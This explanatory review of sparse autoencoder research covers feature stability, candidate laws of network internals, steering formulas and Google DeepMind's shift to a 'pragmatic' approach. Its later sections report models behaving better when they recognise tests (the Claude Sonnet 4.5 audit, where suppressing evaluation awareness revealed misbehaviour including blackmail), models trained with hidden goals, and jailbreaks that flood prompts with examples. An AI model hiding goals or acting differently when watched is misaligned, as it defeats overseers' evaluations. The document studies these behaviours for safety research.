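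This is a good defence of splitting, because researchers may want coarse units for one purpose and fine ones for another. It works less well for seed dependence, because a random seed doesn't correspond to any research goal. Two researchers who choose the same SAE settings may get dictionaries that mostly differ, whereas two biologists who both decide to study cells will find the same cells. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers also label and steer dictionary entries one at a time, so it isn't enough for a dictionary to be useful as a whole. When they trained a probe on the five best entries for a concept, the best frozen versions were still only 3 to 8 per cent behind the trained SAEs.

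Sharkey and colleagues think progress is possible without settled foundations, because even confused concepts can be useful. The history of the thermometer supports this view. But two groups can't test the same claim about an SAE entry if only one group's SAE has that entry. They might be able to test a claim about a common, stable feature, or about a whole plane, such as the one containing the circle of months.

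Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds, alongside reconstruction error. They add that few published comparisons of SAE designs have rigorously accounted for differences between seeds. Some reported improvements may therefore be smaller than the difference a new seed would make.

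## Does interpretability have laws that predict?

Interpretability's concepts have not settled, but the field might be able to borrow some from a neighbouring one, as Biot and Savart borrowed Coulomb's. The closest neighbour is the theory of how neural networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, and call it learning mechanics.

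They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Others become simpler when treated as infinitely wide or deep. Simple formulas describe some overall measurements of real networks. Theorists can explain the effect of several training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Networks with different designs and training data often end up alike.

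Simon and colleagues also want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean that it should state where it breaks down, as physics textbooks do.

Part of the theory already predicts well. Engineers can use one of its rules to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse that rate on a much wider model, where it stays close to the best. This is a prediction outside the fitted range, but it concerns how to train a network, not what the network learns.

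In this picture, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and interpretability is its biology. Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science". They think this is natural, because nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels. They hope theorists will work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the idea that features are directions, and that interpretability researchers will give theorists phenomena to explain.

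### Which laws concern a network's internals?

Many of the best-known laws concern the loss or the course of training. Neural scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Another law concerns sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. When every training step uses all of the data, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. Neither law helps explain what the network represents.

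Neural collapse does concern internals. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues studied networks that sort inputs into C classes, such as kinds of animal. By the end of training, the activations in the last hidden layer cluster tightly around one average point per class. If we measure these class averages from their common centre, they all have the same length, and every pair has the same cosine:

```
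cosine between any two class averages = −1 / (C − 1)
```

This value follows from symmetry. If we scale the averages to length 1 and call their shared cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. The averages are measured from their centre, so they add up to zero, which gives c = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Later theorists showed that this arrangement minimises the usual loss for classifiers when training also keeps the weights small.

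The law leaves out most of what interpretability researchers want to know. It places "cat" as far from "dog" as from "lorry", so it cannot reflect what the classes mean. It also describes only the end of the network, and theorists have only a rough account of how earlier layers separate the classes. Language models can't satisfy it exactly when they choose among tokens (words and word fragments), because the arrangement needs C − 1 dimensions for C classes, and these models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions.

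The neural feature ansatz concerns the other end of the network. ("Ansatz" means an educated guess at the form of an answer.) Let W₁ be the weights of the first layer and ∇f(x) the list of how much the output f changes when we nudge each input number. Then after training:

```
W₁ᵀ W₁  ≈  constant × average over inputs x of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ
```

The left side of the formula shows which combinations of inputs the first layer responds to, and the right side shows which combinations affect the output. If the output depends only on the difference between two input numbers, the same small increase in either one changes the output by equal and opposite amounts. The formula then implies that the first layer responds to the difference but not to the sum.

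Simon and colleagues call this rule heuristic and inexact, though it often predicts the first layer's strongest directions very well. Theorists have only partly explained it. The right side of the formula contains the trained network, so the formula can't be used on its own to predict what a network will learn before it is trained.

Both laws describe averages over a whole layer, and neither refers to features in the sense used in interpretability. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among their open problems.

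### Superposition, from toy networks to language models

Work on superposition has produced a law about features themselves. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Each is present with probability p, at a random strength between 0 and 1. Errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1. The network can leave out the second feature, or store both in superposition as opposite directions.

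We can calculate roughly what each choice costs. If the network ignores the second feature, it can only guess that feature's average strength. If it uses superposition, it makes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability p²:

```
cost of ignoring the second feature:   I × (p/3 − p²/4)
cost of superposition:                 (1 + I) × p²/6
superposition is cheaper when:         p < 4I / (2 + 5I)
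```

When the two features matter equally, superposition gives a lower loss if each is present less than 57 per cent of the time. When the second feature matters a tenth as much, the limit is 16 per cent. A chart of this boundary is a phase diagram, like a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water freezes or boils. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switched roughly where such a calculation puts the boundary.

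This is a prediction about internals with no fitted constants. But it applies to networks whose features the researchers chose, and nobody knows p or I for the features of a language model.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a similar toy network with up to 10,240 features to connect superposition to scaling laws. When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the rest occurred. When superposition was strong, it stored all the features as overlapping directions, and its loss came from interference, which grows with the squared overlap between directions. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m.

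Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open language models (GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and fitted this formula:

```
loss = C / m^a + a part that does not depend on model size
```

They found an exponent of a = 0.91 ± 0.04, where the prediction was 1. If we make a model ten times wider, the prediction implies that the first part of the loss shrinks to a tenth, and the fitted formula implies that it shrinks to about an eighth. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

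The exponent of 1 came from geometry, but the models and their scaling laws already existed, so the derivation explained known results, as Bohr's calculation of Balmer's constant did. It does rule out weak superposition in these models, because the way token frequencies fall in text would then make the loss barely improve with width, and the loss clearly does improve.

It doesn't show that superposition is the cause, though. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which the loss also falls as 1/m, because noise averages out across more neurons, but they think that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. They also acknowledge that some loss comes from processing in the layers between input and output, and that wider models in these families tend to be deeper. They assume that this loss shrinks at a similar rate to the rest.

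They also measured the overlaps between the token directions in each model's final step and found that the squared overlaps fall roughly as 1/m. Random directions would do the same, so this is weak evidence that training arranged them in any special way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the measurements do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers change a model's width or the feature statistics. That test would come much closer to settling the question than fitting another exponent.

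### How does dictionary error fall with dictionary size?

SAEs have an empirical law of their own. With the number of active entries k held fixed, reconstruction error falls as a power of the dictionary size n:

```
error(n) = c × n^(−a)
```

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted this formula to SAEs trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a whole text. The texts were abstracts of astronomy and machine-learning papers. The exponent a ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and increased with k. Halving the error requires a dictionary about 47 times as large when a is 0.18, and over 300 times as large when a is 0.12. According to a survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues had found a similar law in language models. That law holds only when k is small compared with the model's width, and larger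 models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Researchers fitted all of these exponents afterwards, so the law doesn't explain why the error falls at this rate. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers two possible reasons. In the first, each feature needs only one dictionary entry, and the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^(1+a). As the number of entries n grows, the SAE picks up rarer features and its loss falls as n^(−a).

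But on a feature like the circle of months, an SAE can keep improving by covering the circle with more entries. If the loss on such a feature falls as n^(−b), and b is smaller than a, the SAE uses most of its new entries on common circles. Its total loss then falls as n^(−b), and the number of features it finds grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 29 times as many features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because it used most of the remaining entries on a single feature of this kind.

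Both explanations produce a power law, so researchers can't tell from a good fit whether a larger SAE is finding new features or splitting old ones. Michaud and colleagues leave open which applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows how often the true features occur or what shapes they have. Their one reason for optimism is that the SAEs they trained on toy features that also varied in strength stopped adding entries early.

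### Can a formula predict what steering will do?

The most direct prediction about an intervention on activations comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They studied two ways to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. One is to put examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and the other is to add a steering vector. They asked models whether they would say statements typical of, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probability p that the answer matched that persona. Their formula is:

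```
log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a·s + g·N^(1−d)
```

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, s is the strength of steering, and a, b, g and d are constants. The left side, the log-odds, is zero when p is 50 per cent. The formula treats the model as weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. The constant b is the model's initial leaning. Each example adds evidence, but later ones add less. If the persona corresponds to a direction in activation space, steering at a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

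With invented constants b = −6, a = 2, g = 1 and d = 0.5, the model switches to the persona when N passes (6 − 2s)². The switch takes 36 examples without steering, 16 with s = 1 and 4 with s = 2. Behaviour changes quickly near the switch. With 16 examples, p is about 12 per cent at s = 0, 50 per cent at s = 1 and 88 per cent at s = 2. Predicting this point could matter for safety, because people can get round a model's safeguards by filling a prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

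Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average answers on five sets of statements, with up to 128 examples. They left out some steering strengths when fitting, predicted the behaviour at those strengths, and repeated this until each had been left out. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 for behaviour and 0.97 for the switching points. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the main analysis and also tested two models of similar size, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family.

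Testing the formula on omitted steering strengths gives better evidence than fitting it to all the data, but most of those strengths lay between ones used in the fit. The correlation also measures only whether predictions and measurements rise and fall together, so it would still be 1 if every prediction were half as large as it should be. Steering stopped following the formula when it was too strong, worked in only a few layers, and had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model. The formula therefore works where the concept behaves like a direction, but researchers can't tell in advance where that will be.

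Even so, the work weakens the argument that meaning is too hard to put into mathematics. Bigelow and colleagues needed only a way to measure how strongly the model tended to act like a psychopath, not a formula defining one.

| Law | Tested on | Derived beforehand | Fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase diagram of superposition | Toy networks | Where the boundary lies | Nothing |
| Loss and width | Four families of language models, plus Chinchilla | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of about 0.9, and the other constants |
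| Dictionary error | Text embeddings and language models | Nothing | The constant c and the exponent |
| Examples and steering | Three language models | The form of the formula | Four constants |

In these cases, researchers never published a numerical prediction for a language model they had not yet examined and then tested it by measurement. The formula for steering comes closest, and they could test it this way by fitting its constants on short prompts and weak steering, then predicting the effect of longer prompts and stronger steering.

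### Do findings carry over to other models?

Most findings in interpretability are descriptions of circuits rather than formulas, but a description can also carry over to new cases. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from biology. In 1862 Darwin saw an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay nearly 30 centimetres deep, and he predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it lived there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

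Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers rarely make such predictions. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training). When researchers find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2, they usually don't know whether it exists in the next size up or in the same model trained from another seed. An exception is a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues that followed several circuits through training in models of different sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, but the components that carried them out could change.

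*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that a larger sample would not fully solve the problem. Psychologists can at least say which population they want their sample to represent, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on what counts as a representative sample of language models or which differences between models matter. It is also unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 3 in one model need not match head 3 in another.

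Trott borrows an approach from neuroscientists, who compare cells in different brains by their function, connections and activity over time. He proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over from one model to another. His best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that the same token will follow it again.

| Axis | What two models would share | Induction heads |
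|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | Found in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | It forms at a similar point in training | Similar course of development |
| Positional | It sits at a similar depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | It connects to similar components | Always works with a head that looks one token back |
| Configurational | It has a similar geometry, for example in the weights | No evidence given |

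Trott tested the idea on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a set of open models with saved training checkpoints, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. At 16 points in training, he measured each head's attention to the previous token on short stories.

In all four model sizes, strong one-back heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, when the models had read about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier, their scores rose more steeply, and the strongest heads reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more across seeds and sizes.

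Trott's result is a regularity in model internals that holds across 36 networks, far more than most circuit studies examine. But he fitted the curve to the same networks it describes, and all of them belong to one family trained on the same text. He chose the heads partly because looking one token back is simple and obviously useful for predicting text, so less basic circuits may vary more. He also measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what the model uses them for. The finding is precise enough to test, though, by predicting when the heads will appear in a larger model from another developer and then checking.

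Simon and colleagues are more hopeful that separately trained networks end up with similar internal representations, although they list how to define "similar" as an open problem. Barez and colleagues likewise list generalisation as an unsolved problem in interpretability, and report growing calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

Some researchers don't need findings that carry over to other models. Trott distinguishes work that seeks general claims from work that describes one model, where locating the circuit in that model is enough. A company that wants to check a single model before release could reasonably settle for such a description. But it would have to start again with the next model, because it wouldn't know which earlier findings it could reuse.

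## Did disappointing results cause the turn away from sparse autoencoders?

Unstable features and missing laws are good reasons to doubt SAEs, but researchers may have turned away from them for other reasons. The best-documented turn is that of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which explained its decisions in public. (Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that uses a network's internals to explain its behaviour.)

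### From scaling SAEs to a "pragmatic vision"

In spring 2024, the Google DeepMind team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. Some people outside the team already wanted better evidence that SAEs were useful. On 5 May, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, each with a probability p. After the paper came out later that month, Casper scored it in *EIS XIII* (2024), adding 1 − p points for each predicted achievement it met and subtracting p points for each it did not.

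The paper achieved three of the ten and scored −0.74. The score is the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so Casper had expected 3.74 achievements on average, and the paper fell slightly short. He was more worried that the paper never tested whether SAEs could compete with other methods on a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He did not think SAE research was misguided, but he thought hand-picked examples could not show it was useful.

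Three such tests came out between January and March 2025. In the last, published in March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported negative results and announced that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They expected SAEs to remain useful for some purposes but not to transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an interview to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead, and had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

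Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, extended the team's change of direction on SAEs to its whole research programme. Its main thesis is that more interpretability researchers should stop aiming to reverse engineer networks completely and work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) go well, choosing those where their skills give them an advantage.

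Each project should have a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal, and a proxy task to stand in for it. For example, if the goal is to detect deception in future systems, the proxy task might be to catch today's models lying about having faked tests. Researchers should start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if these fail.

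The team still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by its results on tasks. One reason it gives for the change is disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Another is that newer models do things worth studying, such as scheming or recognising that they are being tested. The team considers the promise of the new approach the strongest argument for the change.

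### Detecting harmful requests

For their March 2025 test, Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests because they wanted a practical task on which SAEs should have an advantage. People often disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safeguards. A useful detector must therefore work on jailbreaks it has never seen.

They trained probes on activations from the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a role. They tested the probes on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks. Both sets also included requests that only looked harmful. Some in the training set asked how many words a harmful text contained, and some in the unfamiliar set asked for synonyms of its key words.

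A dense linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few dictionary entries. The team expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. They thought a few meaningful entries would capture what makes a request harmful, while dense probes would also pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Smith and colleagues found that probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) generalized worse than a dense probe at detecting harmful prompts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 entries did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the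 SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap with the dense probe.

They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x′ instead of the activation x. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe's AUROC was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's. It ranked about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. This suggests the SAE discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

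SAEs did help prepare the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the dense probe, since it might otherwise have learned them.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might have done worse in this comparison. He argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues admit that they became less sure themselves. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, or the SAE may have missed or distorted it. The SAE may also have had entries for the accidental patterns.

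Nanda replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but that a large one was a bad sign whichever explanation was right, because people want to detect harmful intent. His reply is convincing about whether to keep investing in SAEs as detectors, but it does not answer Marks about whether SAEs find the units a network uses, because the experiment could not separate the possible causes of failure.

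### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 tasks, so the results depend less on whether any single task suits a method. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline came from the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 dictionary entries. The standard methods used the activations directly and ranged from logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, to small neural networks.

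When researchers try many methods, one of them will often beat the rest by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used one part of each dataset to choose the best method and another part to measure its performance. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The difference between the two results is the gain from adding SAE probes to existing methods.

They expected SAEs to lose when good training data were plentiful, because the dense methods could then learn the right pattern. So they also tested four kinds of difficulty. For two of these, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, the data used to choose a probe would be misleading, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

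| Setting | What they did | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Used up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | Used between 2 and 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | Made 5 to 95 per cent of the examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No average gain |
| Changed test data | Altered the language, names or difficulty in 8 datasets | Often worse |

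In the difficult settings, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but on average this did not improve test results.

A stronger competing probe also removed much of an apparent SAE advantage. The main experiments used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE entries across the whole text, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the competing probe use the whole text too. SAE entries also helped them find mislabelled sentences and accidental patterns, but ordinary probes could find these with more work.

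Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs could still be useful for other tasks. Their study is not fully independent of the DeepMind team's test, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

### Steering

More independent evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for steering models and detecting concepts, mostly by researchers at Stanford University. *AxBench* used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from the labels of existing SAE entries. This should have favoured SAEs, because every concept came with an entry that supposedly matched it, while the supervised methods had to learn each concept from up to 144 examples.

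To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make them work a concept into the answer. A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. But a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction gets 0, so a method cannot score well just by forcing the concept into every answer.

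Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs did worse than steering vectors made from the difference between average activations, at both steering and detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive".

One possible defence is that better SAEs would steer better. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could describe its entries and predict when they come on, and its steering with the AxBench procedure. Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better in about 65 per cent and worse in about 35 per cent (Kendall's tau = 0.298).

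The link between interpretability and steering was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active entries, where tau was 0.54. It was close to zero or negative at the two least sparse settings. Wang and colleagues then selected entries by how much boosting them changes the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by about 52 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but the link with interpretability disappeared. Readability is therefore a poor guide to which entries are useful, at least for steering. The improvement also shows that choosing entries badly can make SAEs look worse than they are.

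Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made a similar argument about labels in *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. Language models usually write the labels for SAE entries, and if a label is wrong, steering with its entry will fail to produce the labelled concept. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled entries in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that people attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. If an entry was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball", and rarely elsewhere, they labelled it "baseball". They removed rare tags and entries that had little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each.

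With these labels, SAEs scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their result shows that mislabelled or poorly chosen entries caused part of the SAEs' failure in AxBench.

But Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had already found a good entry, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept can't rely on the SAE having a good entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled texts, which are enough to make an ordinary steering vector without training an SAE. This removes much of the advantage of SAEs, which are meant to work without labels.

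### What the team learned from reconstruction error

Through much of 2024, the Google DeepMind team judged its SAEs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Its designs improved on this measure, and the team also showed that SAEs still worked on very large models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind called this way of measuring progress a significant mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been impressive but was unrealistic, and the team could not say how low the error had to be or what an SAE with that error could do.

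Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer SAE designs did not significantly improve probing, even though they reconstruct activations better. Korznikov and colleagues later showed in synthetic tests that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss almost all the true features.

The team thinks it learned far more by testing its prediction that sparse probes would generalise better, which was mostly wrong, than by reducing reconstruction error. The test could produce evidence against SAEs, whereas any reduction in reconstruction error looked like progress.

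### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's main example of its new approach comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in September 2025. According to DeepMind, the model unexpectedly showed a 0 per cent rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

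A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make steering against such an abstract concept easier.

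The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind doubts this but says researchers must check for it. Lindsey also found that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone, while others led to blackmail. The result therefore depends partly on which vector researchers choose.

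The audit is a good example of a simple method solving a problem that mattered. But it provides evidence against SAEs from only one case, and it came months after the team had made them a lower priority, so it could have confirmed that decision but not caused it.

### What SAEs did find

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know what to look for. While studying why models make things up, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso came across SAE features that seem to track whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Researchers using a related method, the cross-layer transcoder, found that models sometimes plan ahead.

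In another study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning. Google DeepMind points out that the teams' data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which investigators of a real system might not have.

Marks sees a different use for SAEs: controlling what a model relies on when no data isolate the unwanted part. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on their gender. If its training data never separate profession from gender, it's hard to train it to ignore gender. With an SAE, a person can read the labels of the entries and switch off the ones about gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also works well, and Marks accepts that this makes his example less impressive. He still expects harder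 cases where no such shortcut is available.

Tom McGrath, a co-author of the work on SAEs and feature manifolds, defends unsupervised methods more broadly. He considers these methods, which learn from data without labels, the only way to learn something really new. A probe can only find what its user already has examples of, so probes' better results on known concepts don't count against this defence. Nanda agrees that most of the good uses of SAEs are in discovery. He leans towards thinking discovery should be the field's central focus, but he isn't sure.

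### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Some critics think the results should have surprised nobody. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. It also argues that nobody can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

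Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with the record of earlier methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that some of the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in a language model responds to, but their explanation failed when they tried a different set of texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

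This record should have made people cautious about SAEs, and AxBench partly fits their recommendation, since simple steering vectors beat SAEs there. But the argument about compression applies to a complete explanation of a model. A partial explanation, such as a direction for recognising tests, can be short and still useful, and representation engineering also depends on this. "Roughly nonexistent" is also too strong given the discoveries made with SAEs. The article came out two months after the DeepMind team's negative results, although Hendrycks had been criticising the field for years. Casper's probabilities from May 2024 are better evidence of foresight, because he wrote them down before he saw the paper.

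### How much does disappointment explain?

Disappointment explains the decision of March 2025 well. The team had made SAEs its main goal and tested them on a task where it expected them to win. They lost, and the team announced that result together with its change of priorities. Smith and colleagues say that this result alone would not have been enough to persuade them. They also cite the AxBench and probing studies, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, and flaws in SAEs such as feature absorption. Nanda adds that the few successes seemed narrow or contrived, or were limited to discovery.

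The same results changed some people's minds more than others', though. Marks attributes the difference to what people had hoped for. Some wanted SAEs to provide a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which could then be checked for dangerous ones, and they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping activations, so he changed his mind less. He also thinks some of the disappointing results should lower people's estimate of interpretability as a whole, because a task that a simple probe can solve may not need interpretability.

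Disappointment explains less of the wider change in December 2025. The tests on SAEs weakened the case for one of the main tools for reverse engineering a whole network, but none of them measured progress towards that goal. The DeepMind team also cites other obstacles. For example, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. The team also gives positive reasons that would apply even if SAEs had done somewhat better, including the new behaviours of recent models. The team believed at the time that most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven basic research, so the turn was far from universal.

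### Did the returns from exploration fall?

None of these tests measured the fifth sign, falling returns. They compared SAEs with other methods on tasks where researchers already knew the concept, and a method can lose on those tasks but still help researchers discover new things. The study of hidden goals appeared in March 2025, the same month the DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research.

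Google DeepMind reports that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which suggests that there were more concepts to find. To confirm this, researchers would have to sort random samples of dictionary entries by kind, as in Good and Turing's method, and compare SAEs of different sizes. Counting new entries would not be enough, because some may only be old features split into smaller pieces.

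There is better evidence that improving SAEs brought little benefit. Successive designs reconstructed activations more accurately without making better probes, and Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs on chats in many ways with little effect on the results. The DeepMind team also thinks that researchers can now make discoveries more easily by studying models that reason at length, because fewer people have looked there. That is a reason to move exploration to a new subject, but it is the team's judgement, and they give no measurement of how many discoveries either subject yields.

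## Was the turn a move from exploration to theory?

Disappointing results explain why the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing SAEs, but they explain less about what the team did next. The work on SAEs was only partly exploratory, and the work that replaced it was mostly not theory-driven. The change therefore doesn't fit well with the more flattering explanation that the field had matured, so that researchers had formed usable concepts and could start on theory-driven work.

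### Was the work on sparse autoencoders exploratory?

The design of SAEs came from a theory, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If that is true, a set of axes with one feature on each can't cover every feature. A complete list of feature directions must be overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions.

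An overcomplete list creates a new problem, because the same activation then has many descriptions. Take the activation (−1.2, −1.6) from the two-neuron example, with its three directions A, B and C. For any number t, these strengths add up to it exactly:

```
A: 0.6t − 1.2      B: 0.8t − 1.6      C: t
```

Strengths can't be negative, so t must be at least 2. With t = 3, all three features are present, with strengths 0.6, 0.8 and 3. With t = 2, only C is present. To choose between these descriptions, researchers have to assume that few features occur at once, which favours t = 2.

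Each assumption corresponds to a part of the SAE:

| Assumption | Part of the SAE |
|---|---|
| Features are directions that add up | The reconstruction is a weighted sum of dictionary directions |
| There are more features than dimensions | The dictionary has more entries than the activation |
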